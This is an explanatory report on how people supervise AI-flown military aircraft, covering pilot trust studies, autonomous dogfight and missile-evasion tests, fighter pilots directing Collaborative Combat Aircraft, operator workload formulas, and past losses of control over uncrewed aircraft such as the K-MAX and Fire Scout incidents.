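The crew has a better chance of handling slow failures than sudden ones. A pilot has many seconds to notice that an agent is drifting towards the edge of the test area or using too much fuel. A sudden hard pull is more difficult to handle because it may come before the pilot has braced, and high g makes it harder to reach a switch. A second pilot can help watch for problems but experiences the same g.

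### Measuring trust in L-29 jets

The X-62A's safety pilots watched the software during the dogfights, but under ACE's plan, pilots would also manage a battle. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory studied this harder task in L-29s, two-seat training jets with sensors that measure the pilot's responses.

According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI in the L-29 generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out. The pilot being studied could therefore feel real g-forces and watch a real opponent while the safety pilot remained at the controls.

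*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an early live-flight experiment by the laboratory's researchers. In nine combat scenarios, nine pilots worked as mission managers while monitoring an agent that was flying their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, mental workload and performance on the mission task. They looked for signs of trust in how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how much they checked it and how hard they were working, and compared these with conventional ratings of trust.

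Highland and colleagues found that these measures could indicate a pilot's trust during the flight, but not yet whether the pilot trusted the agent too much, too little or about the right amount. For example, a pilot who rarely looks at the agent's flying may trust it or may be too busy to look.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a set of conference slides on autonomy in dogfights, shows that to detect over-trust, a researcher needs to know how good the pilot and the agent each are in a given situation, as well as what the pilot believes. Suppose a pilot would succeed at a task 70% of the time and the agent 60% of the time, but the pilot believes that the agent would succeed 80% of the time. The pilot over-trusts the agent and hands over the task, which lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%.

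Taylor's team tried cockpit cues in virtual reality. One showed whether the agent classed its position as attacking, defending or neutral, and pilots found it useful. Another gave the chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but this was hard to calculate reliably. A third, meant to warn of a coming high-g manoeuvre, was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. The agent reassessed the fight several times a second, so the team had to slow the display's changes to a rate a person could follow.

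A later Iowa study, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tested a system for directing pilots' attention during live combat manoeuvres. The agents only appeared to be in control. With the system on, pilots performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. These results are useful, but a stronger test would be whether pilots noticed a bad manoeuvre sooner.

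The research has continued alongside the X-62A flights. In 2024, two of the L-29s spent thirty days at Edwards, partly for a trust project called Have Fortitude (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*). In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a thesis from the Iowa group, Thompson (2022) set out to find which phases of a dogfight leave the pilot enough spare attention for other work. If the pilot is free to manage the battle only when the fight is going well, the agent would help much less than DARPA hoped.

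### The Gripen E at longer range

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing put Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, in control of a Gripen E, a production fighter. Saab announced that Centaur had flown on three sorties between 28 May and 3 June. It manoeuvred the jet in mock fights beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors rather than sight. On the last sortie the opponent was a real Gripen D.

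Centaur chose and flew the manoeuvres, and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The pilot aboard decided whether to fire and could take back control of the jet. The pilot was therefore on the loop for flying and in the loop for weapons.

Distance gives the safety pilot plenty of time to stop a dangerous approach, since two jets 40 miles apart and closing at 1,200 mph take two minutes to meet. But the pilot cannot judge the agent's tactics by looking outside, because the opponent is only a symbol on a display. A pilot who has let the agent choose the position and the moment may also find it difficult to refuse a cue to fire, and automation bias would favour accepting it.

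The companies' accounts cover only three flights, so they show that the agent could fly the jet in these fights but reveal little about how often it would fail. The Gripen flights were still an important step beyond the X-62A's dogfights, because the agent worked on a fighter that air forces buy and in the kind of fight they expect most often.

### Evading simulated missiles

In autumn 2025, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin used the X-62A to train AI agents to evade missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the aim to Auto GCAS, which automatically keeps today's F-16 from hitting the ground. A future jet might dodge a missile automatically too.

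The agents learned in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. Engineers vary the conditions because no simulator matches a real aircraft exactly, and an agent that has handled many slightly different simulated jets may also handle the real one. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and moved the best through increasingly realistic simulations. According to Aerospace America, at least five reached the final stage, which consisted of about six live flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points (individual planned trials) within those flights.

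The crew took off by hand, chose a scenario and an agent on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then reacted to a simulated missile. The crew took over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety parameters. Trials normally ended with a takeover, so the number of takeovers doesn't measure safety. The number of trials that ended because the agent exceeded a safety parameter would be useful, but neither account gives it.

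Some manoeuvres surprised the crew. First Lt. James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that when one agent needed to go left, it banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling. This lifted the crew in their seats. Capt. Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said agents sometimes did things that pilots would not recognise as a traditional way to evade a missile.

A safety pilot has only moments to decide whether an agent's unfamiliar manoeuvre is a mistake or a good idea that no instructor teaches. Clear numerical limits on g, height and speed help because the pilot can apply them without understanding the agent's tactics.

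The participants said they mainly wanted to know whether the agents would fly the real jet as they had flown the simulated one, and they agreed that the method worked. They did not judge it by how many missiles the agents escaped, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. The missiles were also simulated, so the flights tested the agents' flying much more than their ability to detect a real threat.

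In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. A parallel project that month tested stronger safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by the user.

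### From one test jet to a fleet

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, which limits how many flights researchers can make. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme adds an autonomy kit to ordinary F-16s. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and a switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026).

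On 16 July 2026 DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling a VENOM F-16 in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Photographs from June show the jets in autonomy testing there. The announcement doesn't include the number of flights or how often a safety pilot took over. With several jets, the Air Force could repeat the same test without changing the software, which would produce much better evidence than the X-62A's 21 flights.

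The VENOM jets will serve DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which is moving from dogfights to multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range. Its agents will have to act on incomplete information as conditions drift from those they trained in, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust combat AI in the confusion of war.

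When several AI-flown jets fly together, a safety pilot can still disengage the agent in their own jet, but the other agents may have planned around what that agent was about to do. If the jet suddenly turns away, the others have to notice and adjust, or the takeover may create a new danger. DARPA hopes the work will eventually let pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no safety pilot aboard.

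## Fighter pilots directing Collaborative Combat Aircraft

If an AI agent misbehaved aboard the X-62A, the safety pilots could switch it off and fly the jet themselves. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no cockpit, so the fighter pilot directing it can only send it another instruction, over a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, while flying their own jet.

The US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and about 1,000 eventually, Cristina Stassis reports in Military Times. The public record up to early December 2026 includes one test in which a fighter pilot directed a real CCA, and it involved only one of the aircraft. The idea that a pilot could lead several in a fight still rests mainly on simulations, tests with substitute drones, and older research on how many robots one person can supervise.

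### From the cockpit to the drone

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to control an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet drone that often stands in for CCAs in tests. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) calls this a first for the Air Force's drone wingman effort. According to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*, L3Harris radios linked the two aircraft, and the F-22 carried a computing module called GRACE, which lets the Air Force add outside software to the jet's existing systems.

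A patrol order to a CCA might go through steps like these:

1. The pilot picks a drone on the display, marks an area and selects "patrol".
2. The cockpit software turns this into a message that specifies the drone, the task, the area, the height and the time limit.
3. The data link encrypts the message and sends it, and the drone's radio acknowledges it.
4. The drone's mission autonomy checks the task against its fuel and its permitted airspace, then plans a route and a search pattern.
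5. Flight autonomy converts the plan into a path the aircraft can safely fly, and the flight control system moves the control surfaces.
6. The drone sends back its position, its condition and anything its sensors detect.

The acknowledgement in step 3 proves only that the message arrived. The pilot also needs to know whether the software accepted the task and how it interpreted the task. A human wingman told to defend a point has usually agreed before take-off how far to chase an intruder. The drone's limit is whatever its programmers or the mission planners entered. A pilot who has forgotten that limit may be surprised when the drone turns back or keeps chasing. Showing the turn-back point on the display would help, but it would give the pilot one more thing to read.

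Operators on the ground plan the drone's flight and can command it, as the fighter pilot can. For the YFQ-44A they use a rugged laptop instead of a fixed control station, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force deploys YFQ-44A Fury combat drone with experimental unit*. Control has to pass from the ground to the cockpit and back. Shield AI (2025) says its Hivemind software demonstrated a handoff of control on a Navy target drone in August 2025. The services eventually want to pass control of CCAs to one another in flight. Any transfer can go wrong, as one did in the Predator B crash in Arizona, and with a CCA two people could each think the other is in charge.

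### A standard that lets the software change

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a standard for how mission software and aircraft exchange information. Any program that follows it should work on any aircraft that does. Because the government owns the standard, no company can charge for access to it or use it to keep competitors off an aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) describes avoiding "vendor lock" as the architecture's main purpose.

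In July 2024, Air Force officials said that five companies were competing to develop the mission software but declined to name them. The service confirmed two of them in February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. Collins Aerospace's program, Sidekick, went to General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind went to Anduril's YFQ-44A. Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract in June.

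The standard leaves tactics to the vendors because the Air Force wants them to compete on tactics. Two compliant programs can therefore fly the same patrol order differently. One may hold its position when an intruder appears, while the other goes out to meet it.

A single vendor's program can also change considerably from one week to the next. Shield AI expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. In C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, recalls a flight in an AI-modified F-16 whose testers would collect data, run a million simulations and adjust the software overnight.

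If mission software improved every night, a pilot who flies with drones twice a week would never fly with the same version twice. Pilots know what to expect from Auto GCAS because it always recovers the jet in the same way, but they could not become that familiar with software that changes nightly. Engineers can learn from a million simulations that a new version wins more fights on average, but the pilot needs to know which situations it will now handle differently. Otherwise, even an update that raises the average could surprise the pilot at a bad moment.

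The Air Force could sort updates by their effect on the pilot. Engineers might install a fix to a data format overnight but hold back a change in how the drone responds to "defend" until pilots have practised with it in a simulator. Sorting is easier with hand-written rules than with a trained network, where a small adjustment can alter behaviour in situations that nobody thought to check. While updates are held back, pilots would keep flying with faults that engineers had already fixed, or with tactics that the enemy had learned to beat.

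Safety limits can change much more slowly than tactics. For example, if the flight software always enforces the same minimum distance from crewed aircraft, pilots can rely on that distance no matter which mission program is running.

### Who was in control in each flight

A fighter and a drone described as having "teamed" may only have flown close together. In December 2020 an F-22 and an F-35A flew in formation with an XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small jet drone made by Kratos. FlightGlobal reports that the Marine Corps has since teamed XQ-58As with F-35Bs for missions against enemy air defences.

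The Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July 2025 that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had controlled a pair of XQ-58As in an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilots gave the orders from their own cockpits, which makes the trial more relevant here than many later flights with actual CCAs. However, the F-15E carries a second crew member who can handle a drone while the pilot flies, so its part in the trial is weak evidence about single-seat jets like the F-22.

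In February 2026, the YFQ-42A became the first CCA to fly under one of the two newly announced mission programs. An operator commanded it from a ground console. The Sidekick software controlled the aircraft for more than four hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The flight tested whether the software could carry out instructions, but not whether a pilot could issue them while flying another jet. General Atomics said the software directed the aircraft with "high accuracy", which means little without a count of the commands sent and followed.

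Hivemind flew on the YFQ-44A later that month. The test included a mid-flight switch to a second program and changes to the mission after take-off (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). Pilots will need to be able to change the mission in flight because few air battles go as planned.

Also in February, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 over California through waypoints, patrol patterns and simulated attacks on other aircraft. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) places the pilot's interface aboard the MQ-20, presumably by mistake, since the MQ-20 is uncrewed.

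In the spring, the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit ran an exercise with CCA prototypes at Edwards Air Force Base. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes the unit's commander, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, as saying that a "warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" controlled every sortie. This is useful evidence about whether ordinary units can operate the aircraft. The flying programme continued despite a YFQ-42A crash in April, and in July the unit flew CCAs with crewed aircraft around Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's operational testers observed the July exercise under a new process meant to inform fielding decisions sooner.

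Crewed fighters flew beside both CCA types that summer, and Anduril released a photograph of an F-35A in formation with a YFQ-44A. D'Urso (2026) notes in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the fighters did not control the drones. Such flights help establish that the aircraft can share airspace safely, which is necessary before anyone in a fighter commands a drone.

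The first test with a pilot in command took place in early October 2026. An F-22 pilot gave high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A, whose software interpreted them and flew the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or which software flew the drone. A month later, Shield AI said the software was Hivemind, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

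It is hard to judge how much the test demonstrated without knowing what the tasks were. Redirecting a drone after an opponent does something unexpected requires much more of the pilot and the software than sending it to a point and telling it to circle. It would also help to know how many directives the pilot sent, how many the software misinterpreted, and how often someone on the ground stepped in.

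On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, calls this another first for the software. Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or which models. UA.News credits Hivemind with helping the drones fly as a group but does not say who gave the group its instructions. This test was separate from the F-22's, so a flight with one pilot and several CCAs had not yet taken place.

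That may happen in Emerald Flag, a large exercise led from Eglin. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported on 3 December, in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had flown roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for it. There were no results yet. The Air Force withheld details of the journey for security reasons, although public flight trackers had already followed the drones to their destination.

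Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the experimental unit's director of operations, said the small-scale exercise would be the first to put CCAs into a combined attack with older and newer fighters. He hoped it would build trust. The programme was at such an early stage that he also wanted to find out whether the radio and the "target" button worked properly.

### How much a pilot can take in

Lockheed Martin (2025), which led the work on the F-22 for the first MQ-20 test, described the cockpit controls as "simple and intuitive". But General Atomics' vice president of advanced programmes has admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. The pilot has to look down to use the screen, and in a 5 g turn a 4-kilogram arm feels as if it weighs 20 kilograms. For the February test,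 the companies replaced the tablet setup with software running on the F-22 and a different pilot interface. SlashGear says this made control more seamless, but gives no measurements.

Fighter pilots were already short of attention before they had drones to direct. Roza's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command drone teams* quotes a history of F-16 training that counts 20 key pieces of information on the head-up display and about 16 choices on the stick alone. A former F-15 pilot at Collins told Roza that he couldn't say how many years it would take to train a fighter pilot to be, in effect, an air battle manager as well.

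Collins was working on software that would calculate the pilot's odds of completing the mission. In theory, one number could replace a lot of reading. But in earlier trials of dogfighting displays, it was hard to calculate the chance of winning even over the next 30 seconds, and many more things can go wrong in a mission with several drones.

US Army helicopter pilots have a similar problem. Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, said in October 2026 that giving pilots several iPads and data feeds was the wrong direction, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*. He wants drones that share what they see with each other and manoeuvre around a threat without reporting every sighting to the cockpit. He wants them to work like the crewed scout helicopter that used to fly ahead of the Apaches, because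 its crew knew what he needed and "was not calling me every two seconds".

The scout crew in Baker's comparison knew what to leave out because they understood the mission. A drone that reports only what matters relies on software to make that selection, and the pilot can't easily tell when the software is wrong. If the drone reports nothing, it might have found nothing, or it might have classified an enemy radar as a truck. The pilot can check only by asking for more data, which brings back the workload that filtering was meant to reduce.

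The accounts of the October F-22 test include no workload measurements. A good experiment would have the same pilots fly the same mission with no drones, then with one, two and four. It would record both how well the pilots flew their own jets and how well the drones performed. Pilots under pressure often drop one task to protect another, so the drones could perform well while the pilot misses an enemy behind his or her own jet.

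### How many aircraft can one person direct?

Researchers who study people controlling robots use a simple formula for this:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

N is the number of vehicles one person can direct. NT (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can perform acceptably without attention, IT (interaction time) is how long it needs attention each time, and WT (waiting time) is how long it waits for that attention.

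Suppose a drone can fly unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's time. While the first drone flies unattended, the pilot can attend to four others, so one pilot can manage five drones. If each drone also waits 15 seconds, perhaps because the pilot has not noticed that it needs help, each one takes up 30 seconds and the pilot can manage only three.

| Time left alone (NT) | Attention (IT) | Waiting (WT) | Aircraft (N, rounded down) |
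|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 15 s | 0 s | 5 |
| 60 s | 15 s | 15 s | 3 |
| 60 s | 15 s | 30 s | 2 |
| 120 s | 15 s | 15 s | 5 |

The last row shows why vendors work so hard on mission autonomy. Doubling the time a drone can spend alone makes up for the waiting. The pilot then looks at each drone less often, however, so the formula gives its highest numbers when there is the least supervision.

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues at Brigham Young University developed the version without waiting time in the early 2000s. They were thinking mainly of ground robots, and in their experiments people guided simulated robots through mazes. In a 2008 paper, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied waiting using a simulation in which each person supervised four drones. Including waiting time lowered the predicted limit by up to 67%. The biggest cause of waiting was people losing track of the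 situation and not realising a drone needed them.

Cummings and Mitchell also looked at a highly automated version in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions. The predicted limit still fell by 36%. This version is close to the arrangement Baker wants, and the result suggests that reducing interruptions will help less than one might expect, because people who are rarely interrupted find it harder to keep track of what is happening. However, these percentages are changes in a calculated limit, and nobody counted how many drones the participants could manage before they failed.

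In a 2007 experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance starts to suffer when a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

The formula assumes the operator is busy all the time, so applying the 70% threshold reduces the number of drones one operator can handle. In the first row of the table, five drones at 15 seconds each fill the 75-second cycle. At 70%, the operator has 52.5 seconds, enough for three drones.

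A fighter pilot has much less time than that. If flying, radar, radio and weapons leave a third of the pilot's attention for drones, each 75-second cycle includes only 25 seconds for them, enough for one drone. Directing four would require each drone to operate alone for 165 seconds, even if none ever had to wait for the pilot. At 600 mph, a drone covers more than 27 miles in that time. The one-third figure is a guess, and the real share probably changes from moment to moment, but nobody flying a single-seat fighter can give drones their full attention.

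The experiments were also unlike air combat because the participants sat at desks, with no jet to fly and nobody shooting at them. The formula assumes that the drones need attention at different times, but an enemy attack may make them all need it at once. If a missile appears and four drones each need 15 seconds of attention, the last one waits 45 seconds and travels seven and a half miles in that time. An average of three or five is a poor guide to what happens during such an attack, which is probably when the pilot's instructions matter most.

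Formation flying could raise the limit. If four drones coordinate among themselves, the pilot can give one order to the group, which then counts as one aircraft in the formula. This adds to the importance of the flight of 26 October, since a pilot who can barely handle two separate drones might be able to direct two groups. But a mistaken order would send all four aircraft in a group the wrong way, and the pilot would know less about what each was doing.

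### The case for a commander in the air

Pilots already lead other pilots without flying their jets for them, and supporters see directing CCAs as an extension of that. The Air Force called the F-22 pilot in the October test a "quarterback". A pilot close to the fight sees much that an operator at a distant base does not, and can use a short, direct radio link to the drones. If the drones fly ahead, they can also take the first risks. Kendall recalled that when he asked a crew developing CCA tactics why there was so little resistance to the drones, a young fighter pilot replied that they were going to save their lives.

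Kendall also says that in simulated battles the side with CCAs is beating the side without them and not losing any crewed fighters. C4ISRNET gives no figures, and he oversaw the programme when he was secretary. More importantly, the result depends on how well the simulated links and software work. A simulation with pilots in realistic cockpits is good for studying workload, and pilots can repeat a fight many more times than in the air. But it cannot reveal a weakness in the real drones that the simulation's designers did not know about.

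The radio link between fighter and drone is the bigger weakness in the case for command from a cockpit. Jamming will be worst near a capable enemy's air defences, which is where the Air Force most wants to send uncrewed aircraft. The F-22, the first fighter due to work with CCAs, has older communications equipment than the F-35, and strict limits on its radio emissions help to keep it hidden. Those limits have made it difficult for F-22s to communicate fully even with other crewed aircraft, according to FlightGlobal. An F-22 pilot may therefore have to choose between directing a drone and staying undetected, even when there is no jamming.

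Little public evidence shows how CCAs behave without a link. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the things the Air Force still has to test. Albon (2025), in *Jammed and confused*, describes the problems American drones had under jamming in an Alaska trial. Those were small attack drones, much cheaper than CCAs, so the findings do not carry over directly. They are still a reason not to assume that a system that worked on a test range without jamming will also work under jamming.

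Commanders have long dealt with broken communications by telling subordinates the goal and trusting them to adapt. A pilot could do the same with a CCA by setting a task, an area, a time limit and a rule for returning to base before contact is lost. Those instructions are the pilot's only control while the link is down. A human subordinate who finds a hospital where the plan showed a radar site can see that the order no longer makes sense, but the drone can do so only if its designers or its training prepared it for something similar. Authorizing it to use weapons is therefore a separate and harder matter than authorizing it to fly a patrol.

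Some doubts are about who should command the drones more than whether anyone should. A two-seat fighter or a larger aircraft could carry someone whose only job is directing them. Boeing announced in June 2025 that an operator aboard an Australian E-7A, a radar aircraft based on an airliner, had controlled two of its MQ-28 Ghost Bat drones in flight and a simulated third. The operator worked at a desk with large screens and did not have to fly the E-7A, conditions much closer to those of Cummings's experiments than a fighter pilot's are. But an E-7A has to stay well back from enemy fighters, so its link to the drones is longer and easier to jam.

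The Air Force may eventually rely less on the pilot. Lt. Gen. Christopher Niemi told senators in 2026 that "a robot fighter" would one day be better than a crewed one, and officials expect CCAs to start under pilots' supervision and gradually take on more independent roles, according to NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots*. More independence would reduce the pilot's workload and make a lost link less serious, but it would also give the pilot a smaller part in the drone's decisions.

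## Five losses of control over uncrewed aircraft

A pilot can redirect an uncrewed aircraft only while the radio link works and the onboard software flies it properly. The US Marines lost a K-MAX cargo helicopter in 2013, and General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A jet in 2026, because the software could not keep the aircraft under control. A Reaper in 2009 and a Fire Scout helicopter in 2010 stopped responding to commands, and a Russian Okhotnik probably did the same in 2024. The Reaper was shot at by its own side, and the Okhotnik seems to have been too.

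### K-MAX in Afghanistan

Kaman Aerospace built the K-MAX as a piloted helicopter for lifting logs on a line. Lockheed Martin adapted it to fly with or without a pilot, and two reached Afghanistan in November 2011. The Marines wanted to keep supply trucks off roads where insurgents planted bombs. The first delivery, on 17 December, took about 3,500 pounds of supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne, according to Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014). The planned six-month trial lasted about two and a half years.

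Operators used a rugged laptop and a video game controller. The helicopter flew without a crew, but a pilot had to climb in to start it and shut it down. According to NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’*, the two helicopters flew 485 sorties in their first deployment up to May 2012, all at night, and were fully fit for their missions 90% of the time. They flew in rain and dust that kept other helicopters on the ground.

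By the end, the helicopters had flown more than 1,950 sorties in about 2,150 hours and delivered 4.5 million pounds of cargo, or roughly 2,300 pounds a sortie. Lockheed Martin (2014) gives the same weight but does not mention that one K-MAX crashed. One crash in 2,150 hours is about 47 per 100,000 hours, nearly eight times the Gray Eagle's five-year average for serious accidents. But with only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 260 per 100,000 hours. The K-MAX crash injured nobody, and a fairer comparison would be with the truck convoys, where a bomb could kill several people at once.

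An unmanned K-MAX helicopter crashed near Camp Leatherneck in Afghanistan on 5 June 2013. A Marine spokesman said that it was in autonomous mode, delivering cargo to a set location "without the input of a UAV pilot", according to KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). The Marines later released the crash report to the Washington Post under freedom of information law. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 156603* (2013), a short entry in a database that users can edit, says that the $11.1 million helicopter met a tailwind that nobody had forecast as it approached the landing zone. It was carrying 2,000 pounds of supplies on a line.

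Helicopters normally approach into the wind. With the wind behind it, a helicopter crosses the ground faster and has to brake harder to stop over the landing zone. The load keeps moving forward as the helicopter slows, and starts to swing. On a line of length L, each full swing takes approximately

T = 2π√(L/g),

or about 10 seconds for a 25-metre line. A pilot can damp the swing by accelerating the helicopter in the direction the load is moving, but the timing has to be right. If the correction comes a quarter of a swing late (2.5 seconds here), it does not damp the swing at all. If it comes five seconds late, it pushes the wrong way and makes the swing bigger.

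An operator at a laptop has to notice the swing, decide what to do and send a command, without feeling the load tug at the helicopter. The K-MAX controls may have made this harder. A year before the crash, Maj. Kyle O'Connor, who led the first detachment, told NAVAIR staff that the interface was too simple. Its designers had meant it for an untrained marine, and he said his highly trained operators "could have handled a lot more control". The database entry does not cover what the operators did in the last seconds, so the timing shows only why saving the helicopter would have been difficult.

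The flight autonomy failed by continuing an approach that did not suit the actual wind. A rule to break off and approach from the other side might have saved the helicopter, if the software could have measured the wind early enough. Another K-MAX replaced it, and the deployment continued for about a year. The accounts of its return mention no changes to the software or procedures.

### What an aircraft does when the link fails

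An uncrewed aircraft carries instructions for the loss of its radio link, which planners load before take-off and crews may update during the flight. The details vary, but a typical sequence has five steps:

1. **Wait.** The software starts a timer when commands stop arriving, because most interruptions are short.
2. **Climb.** Height helps the aircraft clear hills and extends the range of a direct radio link. The transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, may also switch to an emergency code.
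3. **Return.** The aircraft follows a stored route to a holding point or to its base, and may circle there while the crew tries to reconnect.
4. **Land.** If it has automatic landing, it can land by itself. Otherwise it needs a crew at the airfield with a working link.
5. **End the flight.** If it cannot land, it may fly into an empty area or shut down its engine before it runs out of fuel somewhere worse.

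The length of the wait is a compromise between avoiding unnecessary returns and limiting how far the aircraft flies without a link. Suppose a link drops out ten times an hour, for three seconds on average, and the chance of an outage lasting longer than t seconds is e^(−t/3). A 10-second timer would start an unnecessary return about once every three hours, and a 30-second timer about once every 2,200 hours. But a jet at 600 mph covers five miles in 30 seconds, which matters if it is heading for a border.

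The benefit of climbing is also easy to estimate. Over smooth ground, a direct radio link reaches roughly

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With a 10-metre mast on the ground, an aircraft at 300 metres is in range out to about 84 km. At 3,000 metres, the range is about 239 km. Climbing does much less for a satellite link, unless a mountain was blocking it.

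A link can also fail in only one direction. On 13 May 2009 a Predator lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). An aircraft in this state may still be receiving commands, in which case its lost-link timer does not start. The crew, without video or instruments, may have to stop transmitting to make the aircraft return. This Predator never came back, and searchers found no crash site.

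Three weeks earlier, another Predator, carrying a Hellfire missile, had lost contact and failed to return, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). In a 2017 loss, investigators blamed a lost link and the failure to restore it, "for unknown reasons", according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED*. A lost link can also be a symptom of another failure. An electrical fault, for example, can disable both the radio and the computer that is supposed to fly the aircraft home along its stored route.

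A lost-link routine can also take effect at a bad moment. In September 2020 a Reaper was rolling along a runway in Kuwait after landing when another crew tried to launch a different Reaper on the same radio frequency. The first aircraft lost its command link and began an uncontrolled turn to the left. Its lost-link procedures then took effect while it was still on the ground, and it left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* (2021). A frequency mix-up between two friendly crews was enough to trigger procedures that are meant for flight and are not much help on a runway.

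### Fire Scout near Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The lost-link program should have brought it back to base (FlightGlobal, 2010). Instead, the helicopter flew northwest for about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer edge of the restricted airspace around Washington (Flying, *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*). It was still about 40 miles from the city (CBS News, *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*).

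The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter as it was about to start the lost-link routine. The software abandoned the routine and kept the helicopter on its course.

A race condition is a fault that depends on the order of two nearly simultaneous events. The Navy did not publish the faulty logic, but a simple version could work like this. The timer runs out and the software starts the return. One late message then arrives, so the software records that the link is back and cancels the return. The link fails again, but nothing restarts the timer. Each rule makes sense alone, and a tester who cuts the link once and leaves it off would never find the problem, because it appears only when the link flickers, as real links do when they fail.

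Operators knew that they had lost contact with the helicopter, and roughly where it was, because its transponder signalled lost communications and Navy controllers stayed in touch with the Federal Aviation Administration. They also had time to respond, since 23 miles takes about 15 minutes at 90 mph. A second ground control station was a better backup here than the lost-link software. Operators switched to it, which restored the link, and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field, a nearby part of the base.

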